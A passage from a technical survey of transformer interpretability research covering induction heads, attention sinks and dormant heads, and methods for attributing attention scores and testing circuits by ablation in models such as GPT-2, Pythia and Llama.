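Head 3.6 behaves differently again when the question involves an identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged. Given "dc = c", d is the identity, so the answer to "dp =" must be p. Another head, 3.1, raises the scores of both d and p. Head 3.6 attends to earlier statements involving the identity and lowers the score of d, which leaves p as the answer.

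The same head, with the same OV matrix, raises the token it copies in some sequences and lowers the identity token in others. Attention weights are never negative, so the change must come from the vectors the head reads. The embedding of a letter such as d cannot mark it as the identity, because d has a different role in other sequences, so earlier layers must have added that information. A table built from the letters' embeddings could show that the head copies, but not when it will suppress the identity instead.

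### Which vectors to use in a copying test

The most faithful test of copying runs the model on text, takes the residual vectors that the head receives at the positions it attends to, applies the normalisation, and multiplies the results by $W_UW_{OV}$. For a head in the first layer, the residual vectors are the raw embeddings plus any position information that the model adds to the stream. For later heads, the choice of input limits what the test can detect.

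| Input to the OV table | Requires running text | What the table leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | No | Everything that earlier layers add |
| First MLP layer's output for each token alone | No | Information from the surrounding text and from later layers |
| Residual vectors recorded at attended positions | Yes | Functions that the chosen texts don't trigger |

For heads that read the first MLP layer's output, the effective OV circuit is a better first test than the raw table, but it still treats each token in isolation. It can show that a head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", but not that another head copies "windowpane" from the vector at "ane", or that head 3.6 suppresses a letter determined by the context.

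A later head with a low copying score on raw embeddings can still copy tokens from the representation that earlier layers have built, or copy whole words. To rule out copying on a given kind of text, a researcher has to test the head on vectors from that text. If the head writes meanings that later layers turn into words, the test also has to measure the model's final predictions, as Feucht and colleagues did with patching.

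## Induction heads that stay inactive on ordinary text

Most positions in ordinary text don't continue a repetition, so an induction head usually finds no match and attends mainly to a sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, a July 2026 preprint by Hengyu Li, compares the same heads on ordinary text and on repeated random tokens in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B.

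The ordinary text came from the Pile, a public collection of training text, in 128-token passages that started with BOS. On these passages, GPT-2's induction heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 put 79–97% of their attention on BOS. Li then used a random sequence followed by an exact copy of itself, and the heads changed from dormant to active within that single input. In the original sequence, where there was nothing to match yet, they still attended mainly to BOS. In the copy, their attention to the token that induction would predict reached 84–93%.

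Previous-token heads were already active on ordinary text, and in the repeated sequences they kept 99% of their attention on the preceding token. This suggests that the induction heads were inactive on ordinary text because they had no match to attend to, rather than because they lacked a record of which token came before.

Natural text can also activate induction heads if it contains the right repetition. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7b. These heads attended strongly to the repeated item in sentences built around one, but not in control sentences. But *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) attributes less than 2% of Mistral-7B's attention to the classic induction pattern across 100 prose passages of 2,048 tokens each. The heads may still be important where the pattern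 occurs, since their share of attention doesn't measure how much they improve predictions.

### What the Kreiss constant measures

Li summarises each head's attention pattern with the Kreiss constant, which indicates how much repeatedly applying a matrix can amplify a vector before the effect dies away. An attention pattern is a matrix $A$ with one row for each current position and one column for each position it can attend to. Applying $A$ once replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and applying it again averages those averages.

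The first position can attend only to itself, so repeated averaging eventually gives every position the vector at BOS. This end state is the same for every head, so Li subtracts it. If $P$ is the matrix with ones in the first column and zeros elsewhere, the remainder is $D=A-P$, and $A^k=P+D^k$ for every $k\ge1$. The Kreiss constant of $D$ is

$$K(D)=\sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\bigl\lVert (zI-D)^{-1}\bigr\rVert_2,\qquad K(D)\le\sup_{k\ge0}\lVert D^k\rVert_2\le e\,n\,K(D),$$

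where $n$ is the number of positions and the norm of a matrix is the most it can lengthen a vector. The constant is never below 1. Without the subtraction, it came out at 11.3, the square root of 128, for every pattern Li tested, whether real or random.

A sequence of four positions is enough to see the difference between two kinds of head. If a head puts all its attention on BOS from every position, $A$ equals $P$, so $D$ is zero and its constant is 1. A perfect previous-token head has

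$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\-1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $D$ is 1.73, the norm of $D^2$ is 1.41, and $D^3$ is zero. The head moves information one position at a time, so it takes three applications for BOS to replace all the other information. The eigenvalues of $D$ are all zero for both heads, so we can't use them to distinguish a head that moves information from one that does not.

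GPT-2's induction heads had constants of 1.0–1.6 on ordinary text and 2.0–2.8 on the repeated sequences. This fits the change in attention, since an active induction head moves information forward by a fixed distance, from the first copy to the second. However, a model applies each head's attention pattern only once per pass, and the constant describes the shape of that pattern, not how much the head writes.

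### Controls and limits of the comparison

A pattern's constant depends partly on how concentrated the attention is in each row. To control for this, Li shuffled each row's weights among the positions it can attend to, which keeps the attention equally concentrated but moves it to arbitrary positions. On ordinary text, head 5.1 had a median constant of 1.00, compared with 8.64 for its shuffled versions. Relative to shuffled versions from the same kind of text, the constants of GPT-2's induction heads rose by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.3 on repeated sequences.

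Most heads have a low constant on ordinary text, so a low constant doesn't identify induction heads. About 86% of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, and 99.7% in Llama-3-8B, had constants significantly below those of their shuffled versions. The change in the constant between the two kinds of text is more informative. It correlated with the heads' induction scores at 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia, but only 0.18 in Llama. With 1,024 heads, a correlation of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token also became more active, so the change isn't specific to induction.

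Li then tested how well different families of measures predict how strongly a head acts as an induction head. One family consisted of standard measures, such as attention to BOS and how spread out the attention is. Another was based on the Kreiss constant, and Li also tested the two combined. In the detailed results, the standard measures explained about 60% of the variation, although Li writes in the list of contributions that every family failed. The Kreiss-based measures failed a pre-registered test of whether they did better than the standard measures or added anything to them. No family predicted which heads' removal would harm the model most.

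The experiment used only 8 to 32 passages per condition and analyzed attention patterns but not OV circuits. It shows that the induction heads attend to BOS on ordinary text, but it does not show that they write little to the residual stream on such text. Li also thinks the switch explains why a companion study of static weights could not single out induction heads.

### Why attending to a sink silences a head

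Write $s$ for the sink's position. The head's output then splits into two parts:

$$\text{out}_i=A_{is}\,W_{OV}x_s+(1-A_{is})\sum_{j\ne s}\tilde A_{ij}\,W_{OV}x_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{is}}.$$

If the value at the sink is close to zero, the first part is close to zero however much attention the sink receives. The second part is an average over the other positions, multiplied by the remaining share of attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes this factor, $1-A_{is}$, as an implicit gate. The gate is 0.03 with 97% of the attention on BOS, and 0.21 with 79%. Heads at the two ends of the range Li measured in GPT-2 could therefore differ sevenfold in how much they write, even if everything else were equal.

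The same paper reports that value vectors at the first token have nearly zero length in several language models, and that setting them to exactly zero causes almost no loss of performance. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the values at BOS in Llama-3.1-8B are much shorter than those at other tokens, even though the residual-stream vector they are computed from is much longer in almost every layer.

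Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head with nearly all its attention on one position can be silent only if the value there is small. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The length of the sink's value is then at most

$$\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

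For example, if the sink gets 97% of the attention, $V$ is 1 and the output's length is at most 0.05, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.08. The other positions share only 3% of the attention, which is too little to offset a longer vector.

This arrangement is common in large models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* cites a measurement that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B goes to BOS. The heads it identifies as part of an induction-like mechanism also attend to BOS, mostly at positions that don't affect the answer.

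### How a head learns to be silent

Guo and colleagues studied how this behaviour develops by training a small transformer on a task in which copying is only sometimes right. The task uses 64 characters, and three of them, "t", "e" and the space, act as triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". After any other character, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from the character pairs in a collection of Shakespeare's text.

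The model had a single layer with one attention head and one MLP. At triggers, the trained head attended to the preceding character and copied it. At all other characters, it attended mainly to BOS, whose value vector was small. Removing the head's output made copying worse than random guessing but didn't change the other predictions. Removing the MLP's output made the other predictions almost random, while copying remained much better than chance. The researchers call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

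They explain the training process with a simplified model. For a character $v$ that is not a trigger, the logits are

$$\log p_v+\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta+\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,u_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}.$$

Here $p_v$ holds the correct probabilities, which the MLP layer has already learned. $\alpha$ is the attention score for BOS, and $\beta$ is the value at BOS. The text so far contains $M$ characters, of which $M_k$ are character $k$. The head adds $\xi_k$ to the logit of character $k$ per unit of attention. The vector $u_k$ has a 1 for character $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

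The MLP layer's prediction is already correct, so the head can only make it worse. Raising the score $\alpha$ reduces the unwanted copying, which is roughly proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$ once $\alpha$ is large. The extra loss is proportional to the square of this error, so its gradient with respect to $\alpha$ is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. The score therefore grows as $\tfrac12\log t$, where $t$ is training time, and keeps rising more and more slowly.

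Once BOS gets most of the attention, its value vector, $\beta$, has the largest effect on the logits. Training then moves $\beta$ towards a vector that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a vocabulary of 64 and a random starting vector, this makes $\beta$ about eight times shorter. A smaller $\beta$ means that attending to BOS changes the logits less, so attention to BOS increases, which in turn makes training shrink $\beta$ further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. The full one-layer model did both parts of the task almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, but the attention score for BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards.

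The simplified model also allows another solution, in which BOS gets only moderate attention and its value exactly cancels the unwanted copying. This works only because the analysis assumes the character counts $M_k$ never change. In real text the counts vary, and so does the sum that BOS's fixed value would have to cancel. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion for another task with triggers. Any one-layer softmax model with near-zero error on that task must put almost all its attention on a fixed sink wherever there is no trigger.

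Both papers trace the sink to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Replacing softmax with the ReLU function, which turns negative scores into zero, allows all the weights to be zero at once. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a model with ReLU attention can solve the paper's task without a sink. Guo and colleagues trained such a model on their own task, and it learned both parts within about 200 steps without developing a sink.

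### Dormancy in trained language models

Guo and colleagues found a similar switch in head 16.25 of Llama-2-7B. The head attends mainly to the BOS token on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the loss on code and hardly changed it on Wikipedia, which is better evidence of dormancy than the attention pattern alone. They don't identify what the head does on code, so it may not be a copying head. They chose it because the condition for its activity was easy to interpret, and they report that many other heads depend on context in less obvious ways.

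During OLMo-7B's training, attention to the sinks in layer 24 rose quickly to over 90%, and the value vectors at the sinks became much shorter than those at other tokens. This agrees with the small model, although the measurements came from a single short prompt about summer and winter. OLMo has no BOS token, so the sinks were the first word and a full stop.

In Pythia-410m, the shift towards attention sinks came mostly after the model had learned its main attention circuits. Li found no difference between the Kreiss constants of real and shuffled patterns after 1.1 billion training tokens. The difference reached half its final size at 8.4 billion tokens, and by the end of training it was largest for induction heads. These heads appear to learn the induction pattern first and become inactive on ordinary text later.

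### Other explanations of attention sinks

A sink that has little effect in one head may carry information in another. Fesser and colleagues distinguish silent sinks, where the sink token's value vector is very small, from broadcast sinks, where it has ordinary length and the head adds nearly the same non-zero vector at many positions. Both look like a bright vertical stripe on an attention map because many positions attend to the same token.

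Both kinds of sink occur in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Setting a silent sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value changed them a lot. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero also had a large effect. In vision models trained with a gate that lets a head switch off its output directly, silent sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A sink that remains after a gate is added may therefore do something other than switch off a head's output. These experiments don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models, where near-zero values at the first token support the silent explanation.

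One proposal for why a particular token becomes the sink is that a few dimensions of the residual stream take extremely large values there. Li tested this in Llama-3-8B by replacing the values of three such dimensions after every layer. Attention to BOS fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The same intervention left the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m in place, so the cause probably differs between models. The test used only eight passages, and the intervention greatly increased the loss in all three models, so it damaged more than the sinks.

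Li also suggests that sinks stabilise a deep model by limiting how much attention mixes information between positions. This fits the no-op explanation, because an inactive head mixes nothing. The two explanations differ on why training would favour sinks, and the measurements of trained models don't establish why it does.

### Scoring inactive heads

Removing the heads that attend most strongly to the first token would do little harm if such attention were a reliable sign of inactivity. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this criterion with 11 others in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some scores use the spread of attention or the length of value vectors. The most successful score divides the average length of a head's output over all positions by the average for all heads in the same layer.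 A head with a score of 0.1 has outputs a tenth as long as the layer's average.

For every input, the researchers scored all the heads and set the output of those beyond a threshold to zero. They then varied the threshold to find how many heads they could silence while keeping average accuracy within 1% of the intact model's:

| Test | Heads silenced, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads silenced, using the best of the other 11 scores |
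|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 10.0% | 21.4% |

The figures are averages over the 14 models. The last column has some advantage because it uses whichever score worked best for each model. Attention to the first token was the best criterion for three models on MMLU, but in others it was far behind the best alternative. The gap was especially large in the fine-tuned OLMo models, where attention to the first token found about 2% of heads and the best alternative found about 20%.

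Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo-2-7B divides its attention between two sinks. A head can also write little because it attends to many tokens that all have small values. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* finds that in Mistral-7B, about a sixth of the attention outside the sinks goes to distant commas, articles and line breaks. This attention appears to have no more function than attention to a sink. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, two newer open models, don't need a sink token. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which takes up attention without contributing a value, and Qwen3-Next has an explicit gate on each head.

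Attention to the first token also depends on the text's length, because a longer text gives a head more tokens to attend to. To select 15% of the heads in one OLMo model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token attention threshold of 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA. The thresholds for the relative length of a head's output vector were much closer, at 0.46 and 0.44. But a short output vector can still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction, so the researchers checked their scores by removing the heads.

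All three tests in their check, including MMLU, are multiple-choice. Silencing a head could therefore leave the scores unchanged even if the head is important for repeating a name or a line of code in ordinary writing.

### From one text to every text

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to silence separately for each input, so a head silenced on one question could stay active on the next. The 12.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that 12.2% of heads are always inactive. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* cites this work to support a stronger claim, that a fixed group of heads makes most of the contribution and the others contribute little to any task. The experiment can't establish that, because it never silenced the same group on every input.

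As further evidence, the paper reports each head's average gate, $1-A_{is}$, over all the tokens in a sample. Many heads have low averages, but an average can hide rare activity. Suppose an induction head has a gate of 0.9 at the 2% of positions where it finds a match and 0.05 everywhere else. Its average is only 0.067, even though the head may be essential at the positions where it is active.

A researcher can show that a head is inactive on one text by measuring its output at every position and checking that removing it doesn't change the predictions. The claim that it is inactive on a whole class of texts also needs a large enough random sample. If a head is inactive on all of $n$ independently chosen texts, we can be 95% confident that it is active on no more than a share $1-0.05^{1/n}$ of texts from the same source. This limit is 31% for 8 texts, 9% for 32, 1% for about 300, and 0.1%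 for about 3,000. The texts should also be as long as those the claim covers, because repetitions are less likely to occur in a short passage.

These limits apply only to text from the same source as the sample. Head 16.25 of Llama-2-7B responds to code, so it could have looked permanently inactive in a sample of Wikipedia articles, however large. The sample therefore has to include different kinds of text, such as code, lists, dialogue and other languages, and the researcher should report the highest activity in each kind as well as the average.

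Random sampling is also inefficient when we already suspect what activates a head. GPT-2's head 5.1 looks inactive on ordinary passages, but a single repeated sequence of random tokens activates it. Any test of whether an induction head is permanently inactive should include such sequences, preferably with repeated blocks of different lengths and at different distances. If the head stays inactive on all of them, its weights may be unsuitable for induction, or the earlier layers may not supply the information about preceding tokens that it needs to find a match.

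## When the matching signal does not reach an induction head

To find out whether an inactive induction head has unsuitable weights or lacks a matching signal, researchers break its attention score down by source and look for the term that carries the match. They can then remove that term from the head's input, without changing its weights, and see whether copying stops.

### Expanding an attention score

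The residual-stream vector at each position is a sum of what the earlier components wrote there. If $u_i^a$ is component $a$'s contribution at position $i$, the score before softmax is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_a\sum_b (u_i^a)^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j^b .$$

Each term pairs one source of the query with one source of the key. Elhage and colleagues computed such terms from the weights, for all pairs of tokens at once. Here the vectors come from a run on a particular text, so the terms add up to the score the head computed for that text. If the model has LayerNorm, the researcher must also fix each vector's standard deviation at its value from that run.

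To examine a single earlier head, it is enough to split each vector into that head's output, $h$, and everything else, $\bar x$. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out the result:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij}=\bar x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\bar x_j+\bar x_i^{\top}W_{QK}h_j+h_i^{\top}W_{QK}\bar x_j+h_i^{\top}W_{QK}h_j .$$

The second term is K-composition, which carries the matching signal in a standard induction head. The third is Q-composition. In the fourth, the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key.

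Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a term's effect on attention to the matching position depends on how much the term differs between that position and the others. Even a large term may have no effect. In the earlier example, BOS A B C A, adding 10 to all five scores would create a term larger than any other, but B would still get 94.6% of the attention.

### Matching the neighbours of a masked token

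Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, used this expansion to study masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions and can use the text on both sides of a gap. If a text contains X A Y and later X [mask] Y, the model can find A by matching X on the left, Y on the right, or both.

Every masked position has the same embedding, so the query can't come from the current token here. An earlier layer must first write the neighbouring tokens into the residual stream at the mask. Catruna and Radoi found that two kinds of first-layer head do this, one attending to the previous token and the other to the next. They do the same at the earlier A, so a second-layer induction head can match the mask with A by their neighbours.

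This match is the term in the expansion where the same first-layer head contributes to both the query and the key. In the induction heads of six attention-only models with two or three layers, this term added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score at the correct position, and no other term reached 2.4. The researchers had replaced LayerNorm's varying division with a constant, folded it into the weights, and briefly fine-tuned the models. This made the expansion exact, and the two-layer models still predicted text about as well as before.

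A matching score of 2.7, the bottom of the range, is too small to explain the heads' attention by itself. The sequences had 512 tokens, so if every other position scored zero, a score of 2.7 would put only about 3% of the attention on the correct position, and a score of 8.3 would put 89% there. The selected heads put 25–70% of their attention on the correct position. A head with a small matching term must therefore have other terms that raise the correct position's score, or negative scores at other positions.

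Ablation confirms that the neighbour records matter. The induction score, which measures how much a repetition raises the log-probability of the correct token, was 3.5 to 4.7 nats when the model copied from earlier text. Replacing the main previous-token head's output with its average lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats. Removing the main next-token head had a similar effect.

### Changing the text instead of the head

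In the same models, Catruna and Radoi kept the answer in the text but changed how many of its neighbours matched the neighbours of the mask. With no matching neighbours, the induction score was 0.03 nats. It rose to 2.28 with one matching token on each side and to 4.29 with two, and longer matches added almost nothing. These scores mean the correct token became about 10 times as likely with one match on each side and 73 times as likely with two.

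The head's weights were the same in all these tests. With no matching neighbours, the first-layer heads could still record the tokens next to the mask, but those records didn't match the ones at the answer.

Masking the tokens near the gap removes the information itself, and it lowered the score to about 0.5 nats even though the answer was still in the text. But when two tokens on each side of the gap stayed visible, masking up to 90% of the text did not lower the score. In the two-layer models, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71. The induction heads evidently need only a small amount of local information.

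In another test, one earlier passage matched only the token to the left of the mask and supported answer A, while another matched only the token to the right and supported answer B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. Each kind of record can therefore guide copying on its own.

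These experiments show how the matching works in small models without MLP layers on sequences of random tokens, but large diffusion models may use additional or different mechanisms on ordinary text.

### Attributing scores to learned features

In a large model, listing the terms by component is less informative because a single MLP layer may write many kinds of information at once. Knowing that the layer contributed to the key doesn't tell us which kind mattered. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace the components with learned features, which they obtained by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature is a direction that they can often label by looking at the texts that activate it.

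The autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of active features $a_i^f v_f$, a constant $b$, and an error $\epsilon_i$ for whatever it failed to capture. Substituting both sums into the score gives

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Bigl(\sum_f a_i^f v_f+b+\epsilon_i\Bigr)^{\top}W_{QK}\Bigl(\sum_g a_j^g v_g+b+\epsilon_j\Bigr).$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of query-side and key-side features, plus terms involving the constants and errors. If each side has 50 active features, a constant and an error, there are $52^2$, or 2,704, terms. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and rank them by size.

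They also need to know which heads to examine. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, they calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between them:

$$a_s a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top}W_{OV}\,v_s\bigr)\,A_{ts}.$$

Each head's value combines how active the source and target features are, how the head's OV circuit maps the source feature to the target feature, and how much the head attends from the target's position to the source's. Heads with large values carry the information, and their QK attributions help explain why they attended to the source's position.

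One test prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads copied "Sally" from its first occurrence. The largest terms in these heads favoured names, and more specifically the names of aunts and uncles. A separate group of heads had earlier moved information about "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads attended from a first name to the title before it, so even the previous-token step partly depended on meaning.

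The researchers then selected roughly 3–10% of the model's heads and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally". They changed these features only in the calculation of attention scores, so the values at "Sally" still contained the name. The model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts instead. This is the large-model counterpart of removing the record at B in BOS A B C A. The weights could still copy, but the keys no longer directed the heads to the right token. (The researchers describe the intervention as negative steering, which can push a feature below zero, so it may do more than remove it.)

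The experiment required interventions on many heads because later heads appeared to compensate. When the attention patterns of all the other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many interventions produced the same effect. Removing a head's matching signal can therefore make the head inactive without changing the model's answer much.

The keys can also contain more than one matching signal. In a longer version with "Aunt Mary Sue", one term matched "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key. Another matched features for the names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. The two signals interacted little, so removing one might leave the other intact.

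QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but they don't fully explain why a head attends to one position over another. "Sally" may get a high score for the reasons listed, while another name gets a low score because some feature suppresses it. The attributions include this information, but Kamath and colleagues still have to find such cases by hand. They also left the effect of position for future work, although it would matter if the prompt mentioned several aunts. If the autoencoder's error contributes most of a score, the labelled features can't explain it.

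### Finding possible sources in the weights

Expanding a score requires a particular text. Wang instead looks for every route by which one component could influence another. His communication map covers all the attention heads, MLP neurons and embedding matrices in a model. Each pair gets a coupling coefficient, $C$, which extends the composition score of Elhage and colleagues beyond pairs of heads. Wang calls the earlier component the writer and the later one the reader, and shows that

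$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength along its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's total squared strength along its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these two directions. The squared coupling is therefore an average of $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ weighted by $p_k q_\ell$.

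This also explains the score's chance level. In a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$. The weights $p_kq_\ell$ add up to one, so the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$ whatever the strengths are. For a stream of 768 dimensions, the square root of $1/d$ is about 0.036, the chance score mentioned earlier.

In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs had a K-composition coupling at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% were at least two below. In a randomly initialised model of the same shape, 2% were that far from chance in either direction. Since so many trained pairs differ from chance, Wang selected links by comparing each pair with others of the same type and layer distance, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads.

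An algorithm that finds densely connected groups then divided the heads into five groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads that Wang had identified by their behaviour. For each of these induction heads, the strongest K-composition link came from the same previous-token head, 4.11. The method thus found the standard induction connection without running the model on repeated text.

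Wang emphasises that the map shows where information could flow, not where it does on a given text. A strong link means that the later component would read much of what the earlier one writes, but the earlier one might write almost nothing, or the information might not produce a match. The map also omits the term in which one head contributes to both the query and the key, because its normalised size can't exceed the coupling through either side alone. The masked diffusion models rely on this term. A map of them could still contain both separate links, but it wouldn't show that the match depends on using them together.

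### Removing the heads around the induction heads

Wang tested the 30-head group with mean ablation. He measured the induction gain, the difference in loss between a block of 128 random tokens and an exact repeat of it. In GPT-2 small, ablating the whole group eliminated 94.7% of the gain, while ablating only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8%. Ablating random sets of heads, matched to the whole group in size and layers, eliminated a median of 1.9%.

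Head 4.11 has the strongest link to all five induction heads, yet removing it alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain, so other heads must be able to supply similar information or copy by another route. Removing the other 24 members while keeping 4.11 destroyed 13.5%, and removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, although the five induction heads were intact in all three cases.

Part of the drop probably occurred because the five heads lost their matching signal, but the 25 other heads may include weaker induction heads as well as heads that supply information. The reported experiment measures only the effect on the loss. Separating the two explanations would require recording how the five heads' attention changed, or restoring their original keys after removing the others.

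The group ablation gave similar results in some other models, but the controls were less reassuring in several of them:

| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads removed | Rest of group removed | Whole group removed | Random heads outside the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
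| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The percentages are shares of the induction gain destroyed, and values above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the original. There are as many random heads as heads in the group, but they are not matched by layer. Redundancy is most striking in GPT-2 medium, where the five highest-scoring induction heads hardly mattered on their own. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of all heads, so it doesn't narrow down the source of the signal much. GPT-Neo is so easily disrupted that its result is little evidence about this particular group.

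MLP neurons also supply some of the necessary information. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%, but removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. No small set of neurons appears essential, although many contribute a little.

### Deleting two directions

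Wang also tried removing information from the residual stream without removing any heads. He combined the directions that all the heads and embedding matrices use and took the ten with the highest total coupling. From these he selected the two that were most strongly associated with position relative to token identity. If the columns of $V$ are these two directions, the deletion replaces every residual vector $x$ with

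$$x-VV^{\top}x$$

before each layer and before the unembedding. All the model's weights stay the same.

This removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. GPT-Neo is not among the six because deleting random directions removed 60–98% of its induction gain.

However, the deletion also increased the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Wang compared it with deleting the two directions along which the activations vary most:

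| Model | Induction gain destroyed, Wang's directions | Increase in text loss | Induction gain destroyed, directions of greatest variation | Increase in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
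| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

For comparison, guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats. An increase of 8 or 9 nats means the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text, so it isn't surprising they also stopped copying. The evidence is better in GPT-2 large, where the loss on the first block of random tokens hardly changed while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.26 to 10.25. But GPT-2 large's ordinary predictions also got much worse, so the two directions must do more than support induction.

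One plausible explanation is that previous-token heads need positional information to find the preceding token. Without it, they would write the wrong records and the induction heads would find no match. But deleting the two main directions of GPT-2 large's position embeddings removed only 2% of the gain, so a general loss of positional information can't be the explanation. Measuring the attention of both kinds of head after the deletion would show where the process fails.

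In the Pythia models, the method also depends partly on activations. These models use rotary position embeddings, so they have no matrix of position vectors to examine. Wang instead ran them on random tokens and averaged the residual vectors at each position to choose the two directions.

### Which parts delay induction during training

A head may also lack a matching signal because the model hasn't yet learned to produce one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this by clamping parts of the circuit. From the start of training, they replaced selected activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, and let the model learn the rest.

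The models had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, and the model had to give the third image's label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time, the model guessed between the two labels, with an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

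Singh and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain how several dependent parts can produce such a delay. A version with three numbers has the loss

$$\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,$$

so training increases $a$ at a rate of $bc(1-abc)$. If all three start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001. Clamping $c$ at 1 raises it to about 0.01, and clamping both $b$ and $c$ raises it to 0.99. Each part learns slowly while the others are undeveloped, and learning accelerates as they improve.

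In the real models, giving one first-layer head a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed the learning curve only a little. Also providing the head's full output shortened the sudden improvement from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. The induction head still had to learn to match the records and copy the label. When the researchers also clamped the matching, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a long plateau. When they instead clamped the first layer and the copying, it learned the matching almost as smoothly.

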